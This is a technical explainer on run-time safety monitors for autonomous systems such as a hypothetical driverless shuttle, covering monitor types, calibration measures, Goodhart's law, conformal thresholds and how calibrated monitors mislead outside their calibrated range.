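# Trusting run-time monitors beyond their calibrated range in autonomous systems

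## What a run-time monitor is and what it means to calibrate one

A run-time monitor is a component that watches a system while it operates and reports whether the system is working safely, or the probability that it is. Engineers fit monitors to cars, aircraft, mobile robots and underwater vehicles, mainly because these machines now rely on machine learning to interpret sensor data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why a learned component is hard to check in advance: developers train it from examples, so they have no written specification to test it against; they cannot easily trace how it reached an answer; and no test campaign can cover every image a camera might produce. A neural network can also give a wrong answer a high score. The monitor is meant to detect errors that testing missed.

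People also need grounds for believing the monitor. To get them, engineers run it on cases where they know the truth and count how often it is right. The count is good evidence about similar cases, but much weaker evidence about weather missing from those cases, the vehicle after a software update, or a vehicle that has started to choose its route by the monitor's score.

### The component, the monitor and the fallback

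The *monitored component* is the part being watched, such as a network that finds pedestrians in camera images or a controller that steers. The *monitor* reads the component's inputs, internal values or outputs, or another sensor, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The *fallback* is the simpler behaviour that the alarm triggers, such as stopping or handing over to a person. Separating the monitor from the fallback is useful because a correct alarm can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that a drone that simply lands when its perception fails may create new hazards. Ferreira and colleagues instead treat the corrective action as part of the monitor.

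A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers round a fixed loop at low speed. A neural network finds people, vehicles and kerbs in its camera images. Perception is inadequate whenever the network misses or misplaces something the shuttle has to avoid. A monitor estimates whether this is happening, and if it raises an alarm, the shuttle slows down and stops.

### Kinds of monitor

The traditional run-time monitor is a physical-envelope check, a fixed rule over measured quantities such as speed and distance. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. The rule does not have to be learned, but a laser return does not show whether an obstacle is a pedestrian or a car, and a road vehicle that stopped for every return would hardly move.

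An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is within the stated conditions in which it is designed to operate. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a specified approach cone, whose limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. They then corrupted the images with blur, noise and artificial fog. The ODD monitor could not detect this because the aircraft's position and attitude had not changed.

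An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares each input image with reference data, normally the training data, and flags images that are unlike it. The simple version that Dario and colleagues used computes four properties of an image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any of them falls among the most extreme values in the training set, such as the most extreme 1%. A flagged image may still be easy for the network to interpret.

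An uncertainty estimate measures how uncertain the component's answer is. In Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method, engineers run the network repeatedly on the same image, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and use the spread of the answers as the estimate.

An error predictor is designed to predict directly whether the network's current answer is wrong. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues recorded the internal values behind its correct detections on the training images, enclosed those values in boxes, and had the monitor raise an alarm when new values fell outside the boxes. They group uncertainty estimates with this monitor because both require the network to process the image first.

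The last kind monitors a design assumption. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues had verified on a mathematical model that an underwater vehicle following a pipeline would meet its mission requirements, including avoiding obstacles, if certain assumptions held. One such assumption is that the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a fixed error of the true distance. They propose a monitor that estimates the probability that each relevant assumption still holds. Because the vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails, the confidence that all the relevant assumptions hold serves as a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe.

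*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows how these checks differ using the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the sign detector may never have learned it. The sign detector may also fail on some other sign purely because of the settings its developers chose for training. An OOD detector has some chance of flagging the rare sign, but it has little evidence of a failure caused by the training settings, because the image itself need not be unusual.

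### Calibration

Many monitors give a number as well as an alarm, and the obvious reading of 0.95 is "95% likely to be safe". That reading is correct only if the monitor is calibrated. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the cases given 95%, about 95% turn out well. In symbols, for every confidence *c* that the monitor states,

P(safe outcome | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

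Stated confidence above the observed frequency of safe outcomes is *overconfidence*, and engineers have several measures for the size of the gap.

Raw scores from neural networks do not in general meet this condition. A classifier's usual output stage, the softmax, rescales the network's scores to be positive and add up to one. Ferreira and colleagues stress that this is only a normalisation and that it often produces overconfident predictions. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues reports a runway only when its score exceeds 0.695. Developers usually choose such a cut-off to balance false detections against missed ones, and this does not ensure that 69.5% of the detections at the cut-off are correct.

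A monitor that only raises alarms can be calibrated too, once somebody works out what its alarm and its silence are worth. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have gathered calibration data and established, moment by moment, whether perception was adequate. It was inadequate in 2% of moments. The monitor raised an alarm in 95% of these, and also, falsely, in 5% of the others. For 10,000 moments the counts are:

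| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception inadequate | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Perception adequate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,320 silent moments, 10 hid inadequate perception. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages:

P(inadequate | silence) = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.001 / 0.932 ≈ 0.1%.

The chance of inadequate perception is 2% overall, about 0.1% when the monitor is silent, and 28% (190 in 680) when it raises an alarm, so most alarms are false. The monitor is calibrated on these data if the engineers attach "99.9% adequate" to silence and "72% adequate" to an alarm.

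The 95% in this example is the share of moments with inadequate perception that set off an alarm. To judge how safe a silent moment is, a passenger would also need to know how common inadequate perception is and how often the monitor raises false alarms.

A monitor can be calibrated without being useful. One that displayed "98% adequate" whatever the camera recorded would be perfectly calibrated on the shuttle's data, but it would never help anyone decide when to stop.

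### The calibrated range

The 0.1% figure depends on three measured numbers, each of which describes the drives on which the engineers measured it. A monitor's *calibrated range* is the operating conditions, the version of the monitored component and the use of the score for which someone measured its calibration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other learned systems that act physically, similarly limits every claim that a system is trustworthy to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence. It warns against presuming that the evidence still holds after a material change.

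Say the shuttle's engineers collected their data by day and in dry weather. The shuttle's ODD may well also permit light rain. Light rain is then inside the ODD but outside the calibrated range. The designers meant the shuttle to drive in it, but nobody has measured how far the monitor's silence can be trusted there. A dataset can also include conditions outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against the ODD they had written down, only 7,868, about 64%, fell inside. An error rate averaged over a set like that would describe a mixture of conditions that the aircraft is not supposed to meet in that proportion.

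*Version.* Dario and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a given network is correct, and this set differs between networks. If the shuttle's developers retrain the camera network, it will fail in somewhat different places, and the old 2%, 95% and 5% will describe only the previous network. This is true even of improvements, since an update can remove many errors and leave only those that the monitor misses.

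The calibrated range includes how the score is used. During the calibration drives, the score only raised alarms, and the route and timetable determined which situations the shuttle got into. If a planner later compares the scores of several possible paths and takes the path with the highest score, the score helps determine those situations, and the calibration data contain no moments selected in that way. This part of the range is the easiest to overlook because the weather, the camera and the network's software may all be exactly as before.

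### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the problem of use first. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked the British economist Charles Goodhart, who advised it from 1968 to 1985, to find out whether the amount of money people hold was predictably related to variables such as interest rates. He found a fairly stable relation, which the Bank used as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, but it stayed stable for narrow money. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the policy change itself, which set the banks competing for deposits. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

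He turned the observation into a footnote, which he described as jocular, for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such collapses. They write *G* for the goal, which nobody can observe directly, and *M* for the measure that stands in for it. A monitor's score is *M*, and *G* is how safely the system is actually working.

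In the *regressional* variant, *M* equals *G* plus random noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for noise. If the shuttle scores twenty candidate paths and takes the best, the winner's score is probably too high. If goal and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a score two units above average indicates a true value only one unit above. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. These claims are compatible because the correction makes the stated confidence right but does not improve the path. Calibration amounts to this kind of correction for candidates like those in the calibration data.

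The *extremal* variant occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between *M* and *G* no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed to measure. A route planner that selects for the highest scores might send the shuttle down streets emptier and more evenly lit than any in the calibration drives. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

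In the *causal* variant, someone intervenes to raise the measure, and the intervention breaks the measure's link with the goal. For example, the shuttle's developers notice that sharp images score well and add a sharpening filter in front of the monitor. The scores go up, but the camera network finds no more pedestrians than before.

The *adversarial* variant requires another party with its own goals. For example, a contractor paid for each kilometre without an alarm might adjust the camera's exposure until the alarms stop.

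Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only for cases where optimisation causes the collapse. In their basic model of selection, only states that score at least *c* may go ahead. A monitor with an alarm already applies such a threshold, since the shuttle keeps driving only while the alarm is silent. Calibration accounts for this selection, because the 0.1% is the rate among moments that passed the threshold, but it does not account for any further selection based on the score.

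Ordinary *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a component was built or calibrated on and the data it receives in service, involves no selection. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. They class it as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. If the shuttle runs after dark, its monitor may catch far fewer than 95% of the inadequate moments, and the absence of an alarm is then less reassuring than the calibration data suggest. Because nobody selected the night-time conditions by their score, this is a Goodhart failure only in the loose sense that somebody relied on a number outside the range where it had held. The strict sense requires someone or something to choose by the score, such as a planner that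 compares paths or an engineer who keeps whichever version of the network sets off the fewest alarms. Searching for high scores tends to turn up cases where the score is wrongly high, which nightfall may or may not do.

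## Choosing what the monitor detects and calibrating it for a stated range

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Before calibrating a monitor, an engineer has to decide what its alarm should mean, because nobody can count a monitor's mistakes without knowing what it was supposed to detect. The alarm could mean that an input is unfamiliar, that the monitored component has made an error, that the system has left its ODD, or that a design assumption has failed.

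Researchers have built many monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, in the belief that a network does well on images like those it learned from and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how far this belief holds for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They paired each of three public collections of small labelled pictures with nine sets of OOD pictures. Three sets showed classes the network had never learned. Three contained ordinary test pictures that they had brightened, blurred or pixelated. The last three contained adversarial pictures, altered slightly to make the network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

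They knew which set each picture came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and measure its *recall*, the share of the network's errors that it flagged. Even for unfamiliar classes, which the network always misclassifies, the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93. In a typical scenario, then, more than 7% of the errors were on ordinary test pictures, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by design. Recall was even lower for the altered and adversarial pictures. The detector also rejected many altered pictures that the network had classified correctly. In one example, brightening the pictures lowered the network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly.

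The recall of 0.93 depends on the mix of pictures in the test sets. Unfamiliar objects may be much rarer in service, in which case ordinary errors would make up more of the total and recall would be lower.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored them on detecting the network's errors or on detecting OOD pictures. A monitor that encloses the network's internal values in boxes, like the one on the runway network, was clearly the most cautious at detecting errors, but the OOD scores did not show this. They recommend scoring monitors on the errors of the particular network, with OOD pictures included in the test. The same reasoning led them to build the boxes slightly better. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of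 safe operation. Across the 54 scenarios, leaving out the misclassified pictures raised the box monitor's mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its mean precision, the share of alarms that were justified, at 0.68.

The camera network's errors are therefore the better main target for the shuttle's monitor. An OOD detector or ODD monitor is still useful alongside the error predictor, because it can detect when the shuttle has left the conditions in which the engineers calibrated the predictor. Draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes both kinds of check. Under it, applicants should design a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within the specified performance and confidence limits.

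### Working back from the safety argument

An error predictor for the camera network does not reveal that a mechanic has fitted a different camera. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to find such gaps, starting from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers go through the argument claim by claim and work out what could happen in service to make each claim false. For each such event they specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a response. Their example is the pedestrian detector of a driverless car:

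| Claim | What could undermine it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It misses more pedestrians in service than in testing | Misses per 1,000 miles across the fleet exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases represent the operating conditions | Light levels, surfaces or colours differ from those in the tests | Camera images fall outside the test distribution |
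| The test platform represents the real vehicle | Someone changes a sensor or processor | Notice of a modification |
| Sound development makes the detector fit for its task | The vehicle runs different software | An unapproved version is running |

In the example, the detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing. The margin is 10% because a rate that much worse than the test rate would still be acceptable, but would be evidence that something in the argument was no longer true.

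Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use "monitor" broadly, to include maintenance records and incident reports as well as software on the vehicle. A count of the pedestrians a network misses over thousands of miles cannot stop a car in front of a pedestrian. The count also requires a second source, such as another sensor or a person who reviews recordings, because the network does not record its own misses. The method's main advantage is that every monitor has a stated reason, so an assessor can look for claims that no monitor protects. The method has had little testing so far. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate it with one simplified example and leave case studies by independent engineers to later work.

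### Building an ODD monitor

A claim about operating conditions leads to an ODD monitor. Engineers can write its limits by hand or learn them from simulation.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) by hand, using the available training data and their own judgement. They were working towards an air taxi that would not land if a neural network detected people on the landing site. A six-rotor drone carried the camera, and mannequins stood in for people. The ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera tilt of no more than 10 degrees, inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area.

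Torens and colleagues made twelve flights and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Over all the labelled images, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real mannequins) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. On images from inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87, so the monitor was checking limits that matter for this network. But the size of the improvement depends on the flight plan, since they had deliberately flown at 10 and 80 metres, at 15 metres per second and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The network also still missed 13% of the mannequins when the drone was inside every limit and the ODD monitor would therefore raise no alarm.

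On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, well inside the ODD. The recorded images were measured by the same four properties as the runway OOD detector uses: brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The first three looked much the same with and without tape, but the highest edge value with tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1. A threshold between those two values would have caught this fault, while a monitor that checked only brightness, saturation and entropy would probably have missed it.

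Hand-written limits contain only the conditions that somebody thought of. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) instead learned limits from simulations of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. They wrote a short program that set ranges for the time of day, cloud, rain and the aircraft's starting position, and then ran 500 simulations. They labelled each stretch of taxiing by whether the aircraft then stayed within 2.5 metres of the centreline. From these labels they learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". They weighted the learning so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, although it would also raise more false alarms.

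The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow confused the network. But in many simulations the aircraft still drifted off the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the line. No setting of the monitor could have prevented this, because none of its inputs described the runway surface. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks as an input, and the new monitor handed control to a simulated human driver after ten time steps on a marked stretch. They show example runs but report no miss or false-alarm rates for either monitor.

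They found the skid marks by looking at failed runs, and they also describe how to automate this search. A program starts with a candidate monitor, simulates the system with and without it, and collects *counterexamples*, the cases in which the monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm. The program uses them to correct the monitor and repeats the search until the monitor meets a stated standard. The loop can improve how the monitor combines its inputs, but it cannot add an input that nobody has supplied.

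Counterexamples are useful for building a monitor but poorly suited to calibrating it, because failures are far more common among the cases the search collects than in service. To calibrate the monitor, engineers need fresh cases in the proportions they expect in service.

### Writing down the range

Engineers should write down the calibrated range before they collect the calibration data, because afterwards it is tempting to describe whatever they collected. EASA's definition of an ODD is a useful model because it includes the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its limits, and lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. For the shuttle, "daylight, dry, up to 18 km/h" describes both a month of drives at noon and a month of drives at dusk. The monitor's error rate could differ a lot between them, so the written range should give the share of driving at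 each time of day.

The range also needs a definition of an error. Torens and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the hand-drawn box was at least half of the area they covered together. A stricter rule could only have lowered their precision and recall. If the shuttle's engineers count a pedestrian as misplaced when the network is wrong by more than half a metre, their calibration is valid for that definition but not for a tighter one.

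The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. Torfah and colleagues call this lead time the *prediction horizon* and base it on how long the system needs to carry out the fallback. For TaxiNet, it was five time steps. They labelled a stretch of taxiing as safe only if the aircraft met its requirement in at least eight of the ten steps after those five.

At 18 km/h the shuttle moves at 5 metres per second. If it brakes gently to protect standing passengers, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it takes 3.3 seconds to stop, and the monitor and brakes may need another half second to react. The alarm therefore has to come about four seconds before perception becomes inadequate. The earlier figure of 2% was for single moments. Perception is inadequate at some point in the next four seconds more often than that, and this is probably harder to predict, so the engineers have to measure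 the base rate, the misses and the false alarms again with labels that cover the next four seconds. A longer horizon gives the fallback more time but usually causes more false alarms, and Torfah and colleagues warn that people come to disregard a monitor that raises too many.

The whole range, including the version of the camera network and the permitted use of the score, fits in one paragraph. For the shuttle, that paragraph might limit the calibration to one numbered version of the network, on the fixed loop, at up to 18 km/h, in dry daylight with a given share of dusk driving. The calibration would cover errors of more than half a metre within the next four seconds, and the score could be used only to trigger braking.

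### Measuring calibration error

When a monitor outputs probabilities, engineers need to measure how far these are from the observed frequencies. They usually start by sorting the calibration cases into bins of similar confidence. Let *N* be the total number of cases. For each bin *b*, let *n_b* be the number of cases, *c_b* the average confidence and *s_b* the share of cases that turned out safe.

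The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |s_b − c_b|.

The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = max_b |s_b − c_b|.

Both treat a monitor that is too cautious like one that is too confident. A *conservative*, or one-sided, calibration error counts only overconfidence:

CCE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · max(0, c_b − s_b).

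Engineers can restrict the maximum to overconfidence in the same way. Suppose the shuttle's monitor has stated its confidence in 1,000 calibration cases:

| Average stated confidence | Cases | Safe outcomes | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 784 | 0.98 | 0.01 too confident |
| 0.90 | 150 | 141 | 0.94 | 0.04 too cautious |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 too confident |

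The expected error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.019. The maximum is 0.10. The conservative error leaves out the middle bin and comes to 0.013. The expected error of about 2% is an average dominated by the easy cases, so its low value doesn't show that the monitor is safe. In the top bin, the monitor predicted a 1% chance of failure and the true frequency was 2%, so a gap of one percentage point meant twice as many failures as predicted.

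Small bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone can produce a large gap. If the monitor's 60% prediction were exactly right, a bin of 50 would still have 25 or fewer safe outcomes about 10% of the time, so the largest gap in the table may be due to chance. None of these three measures accounts for this.

### Testing 200 predictions

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, objects that a calibration score leaves somebody to decide whether the number is good enough. He replaces the score with a statistical test that accepts or rejects the predictions and has a known rate of false rejections. His forecasts are probability distributions, such as a robot's position with a spread around it. An engineer can read a 95% interval off each distribution. The *interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, which should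 be about 95% if the forecasts are calibrated.

Suppose the shuttle's monitor has predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle 200 times, each time with a 95% interval. If the intervals are right and the cases are independent, the number of outcomes inside follows a binomial distribution with 200 trials and a probability of 0.95. The expected number is 190, with a standard deviation of about 3. With a 5% limit on false rejections, the count has to fall in these ranges:

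| Test | Outcomes inside the interval, out of 200, that pass |
|---|---|
| Two-sided | 184 to 196 |
| One-sided | 185 or more |
| One-sided, with a tolerance of two percentage points | 180 or more |

The two-sided test rejects intervals that are either too wide or too narrow. In a safety monitor, overly wide intervals are a nuisance but overly narrow ones are dangerous, so Valentin recommends a one-sided test that rejects only overconfidence. This test applies the whole 5% allowance to low counts, which is why a count of 184 fails it but passes the two-sided test.

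The *tolerance band* prevents large samples from causing a monitor to be rejected over a trivial deviation. Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, and with enough data an exact test will find some deviation. If the true interval coverage is 94.5% instead of 95%, the one-sided test would rarely detect the shortfall with 200 predictions but would usually reject the monitor with 20,000, even though half a percentage point may make no practical difference. Engineers therefore state in advance how much overconfidence they can accept and test against that limit, which is 93% in the table instead of 95%.

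The tolerance makes real faults harder to detect. If the true interval coverage is only 90%, the plain one-sided test on 200 predictions rejects the monitor about 86% of the time, while the test with the tolerance rejects it about 44% of the time. Engineers who want a tolerance therefore need more data.

A 95% interval is only one level, and forecasts can be right there and wrong at 50%. Valentin first checks a grid of ten levels from 5% to 95%. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection, would together reject a perfect monitor about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten tests. The one-sided test at the 95% level would then accept 181 or more instead of 185 or more. This correction is wasteful, because the ten tests use the same 200 outcomes and tend to agree with each other. Valentin therefore prefers a single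 test. For every prediction he calculates the probability that the forecast had given to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether they are. (He also has a version that runs while predictions arrive in service.)

Passing any of these tests means only that the data did not show the monitor to be overconfident, and a small dataset seldom reveals overconfidence even when it exists. An assessor could reverse the burden of proof and require the data to rule out, at the 5% level, an interval coverage of 93% or less. With 200 predictions, at least 193 outcomes would have to fall inside their intervals, and a perfectly calibrated monitor would pass only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 predictions, it would pass the corresponding test about 83% of the time. The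 reversed test seems better for a safety claim, because under the original tests a developer can make a pass more likely by collecting less data.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A camera that records 15 frames a second delivers 200 predictions in about 13 seconds, nearly all of them about the same scene. Valentin considers the dependence in sequential data typically weak enough for such tests to remain valid. That looks optimistic for consecutive camera frames, and the shuttle's engineers would do better to take their 200 predictions from moments far apart, on many different drives.

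### Setting the alarm threshold by conformal calibration

Many monitors produce a score that is not a probability, such as the distance between an image and the nearest training image. *Conformal calibration* ranks calibration cases by this score to produce an alarm with a bounded error rate.

Suppose the engineers have recorded 99 fault cases, in which the shuttle's perception became inadequate within the next four seconds. The monitor scored each case, with higher scores indicating stronger signs of a fault. The engineers want to miss at most 5% of such cases, so they set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The monitor then raises an alarm at that score or higher.

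The guarantee follows from counting. If a new fault case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the old fifth-lowest, which means that it takes one of the bottom five places. The chance of this is 5 in 100. In general, with *n* fault cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

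k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 19 cases *k* is 1, and the threshold is the lowest score of all. With 18 cases, α(n + 1) is 0.95, which rounds down to zero. No recorded score is then low enough, and only a monitor that raises an alarm all the time can promise 5%.

The misses stay within 5% even if the score hardly distinguishes faults from normal driving, but the threshold will then be so low that the shuttle keeps stopping when nothing is wrong. The engineers have to measure false alarms separately on normal driving.

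The 5% is an average over the sets of 99 cases that the engineers might have collected. Some sets contain too many easy faults, which makes the threshold too high. The threshold they install has about a 44% chance of a true miss rate above 5%, and about a 9% chance of one above 8%. Calibrating on more cases narrows the spread in miss rates.

The guarantee also averages over conditions. Suppose that one fault in ten happens in fog, both in the calibration data and in service. A monitor that misses 1% of the faults in clear air and 41% of those in fog has an overall miss rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. It meets the guarantee but catches only 59% of the faults in fog. The engineers can set a separate threshold for fog, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. That requires at least 19 fault cases in fog alone and a reliable way to recognise fog while driving. If the calibration data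 contain no fog, a new case in fog does not come from the same source as the calibration cases, so the ranking argument does not apply.

### When the monitor's decisions affect its later scores

The ranking argument can fail for a monitor with a memory, even if the weather doesn't change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes such a monitor, which checks predictions of how many operating cycles an engine has left before failure. An AI agent uses these predictions to schedule maintenance, and an attacker might tamper with the sensor data behind them. The monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never increases, and decreases by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. It compares each new prediction with the last few it accepted for the same engine and passes the case to a person if the difference is physically implausible.

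Arunkumar and colleagues wanted the monitor to raise false alarms on at most 5% of the readings from healthy sensors. They first set the threshold the usual way, by ranking individual readings. On one set of simulated turbofan engines, the monitor then flagged 14% of the clean readings.

They trace the failure to two causes. First, each reading covers 30 cycles and shares 29 of them with the next, so successive readings are far from independent. Second, the monitor's decisions affect its later scores. When it rejects a reading, it does not update its record of accepted predictions. If the prediction has really moved, the following readings also look wrong against the old record, so one false alarm leads to several more. The calibration ranked scores as if the monitor accepted every reading, so it did not reflect how the monitor behaves in use.

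The remedy was to calibrate on whole engine histories. Arunkumar and colleagues ran the monitor from start to finish on each calibration engine, exactly as it would run in service, and recorded the share of readings that it flagged. They then widened the thresholds until the average share was low enough. With *m* engines and flagged shares *L₁* to *L_m*, the condition is

(L₁ + … + L_m + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 0.05.

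The extra 1 stands for the worst possible next engine, one on which the monitor flags every reading. Widening a threshold does not always reduce the false alarms of a monitor with a memory, so the method uses each engine's highest share of flagged readings at that threshold or any wider one. With 18 engines, the extra 1 alone contributes 1/19, or 5.3%, which exceeds the 5% target, so the method needs at least 19. With exactly 19, the condition holds only if the monitor flags nothing on any of them. Across all 10,196 test readings, the monitor calibrated this way flagged 2.7% of the clean ones, within the target.

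The new guarantee is again an average, now over engines. It limits the expected share of false alarms on the next engine, but not on the worst one. It holds only if the whole calibration histories resemble the whole histories of engines in service, including the mix of operating conditions and the way the engines wear. The shuttle's monitor would need the same treatment if it smoothed its score over recent frames and discarded the frames it had flagged. Its engineers would then have to treat each trip, rather than each frame, as one calibration example, and an afternoon that yields tens of thousands of frames might yield only a dozen trips.

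## How a calibrated monitor misleads outside its range

On dry days the shuttle's perception was inadequate 2% of the time overall, but only 0.1% of the time when the monitor was silent. Suppose the shuttle now runs on a foggy morning with the same software and fixed route. Nobody uses the monitor's score to choose anything, so anything that goes wrong is due to the fog.

### Hazards become more common

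Suppose that fog makes perception inadequate in 40% of moments but leaves the monitor as good as before. It still raises an alarm in 95% of the inadequate moments and in 5% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives

P(inadequate | silence) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.59 ≈ 3.4%.

When the monitor is silent, perception is now more than 30 times as likely to be inadequate, although the monitor is no worse. If the engineers replayed recorded faults to it, it would still catch 95% of them and pass the test.

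The same calculation in odds separates what the monitor contributes from what the weather contributes:

odds of inadequate perception after silence = odds before × (miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)).

The last factor is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, so silence divides the odds by 19 in any weather. It reduces odds of 2 to 98 on a dry day to about 1 to 931, and odds of 40 to 60 in fog to about 1 to 28.

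Unfamiliar conditions do not always make hazards more common. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. Under many of the new settings, the pole stayed safely upright even though the motion was very different from that in training. Changes in mass made little difference on average, while stronger gravity and a certain range of pole lengths caused more failures.

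Human judgement is a poor guide to which conditions are hazardous. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that the operating domain people describe differs from the one a network can handle, and that relying on the human description creates false confidence. They note that fog and rain, which are difficult for people, need not be equally difficult for an image classifier. Conversely, their paper shows a widely used object detector labelling street art on a building as a bus. So the engineers in the shuttle example would have to measure the 40%.

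### The monitor catches fewer hazards

Fog may well affect the monitor too. If it now catches only 60% of the inadequate moments, the calculation becomes

P(inadequate | silence) = (0.40 × 0.40) / (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.73 ≈ 22%.

Silence now divides the odds by about 2.4 instead of 19. A few combinations show how the two changes interact, with false alarms fixed at 5% of adequate moments:

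| Conditions | Perception inadequate | Inadequate moments caught | Moments with an alarm | Inadequate when silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, as calibrated | 2% | 95% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Dry, weakened monitor | 2% | 60% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Fog, monitor unaffected | 40% | 95% | 41% | 3.4% |
| Fog, weakened monitor | 40% | 60% | 27% | 22% |
| Fog, useless monitor | 40% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, the monitor raises alarms no more often in bad moments than in good ones, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the moment is good. It also raises fewer alarms than on a dry day, so an engineer who judged the morning by the number of alarms would think it unusually safe.

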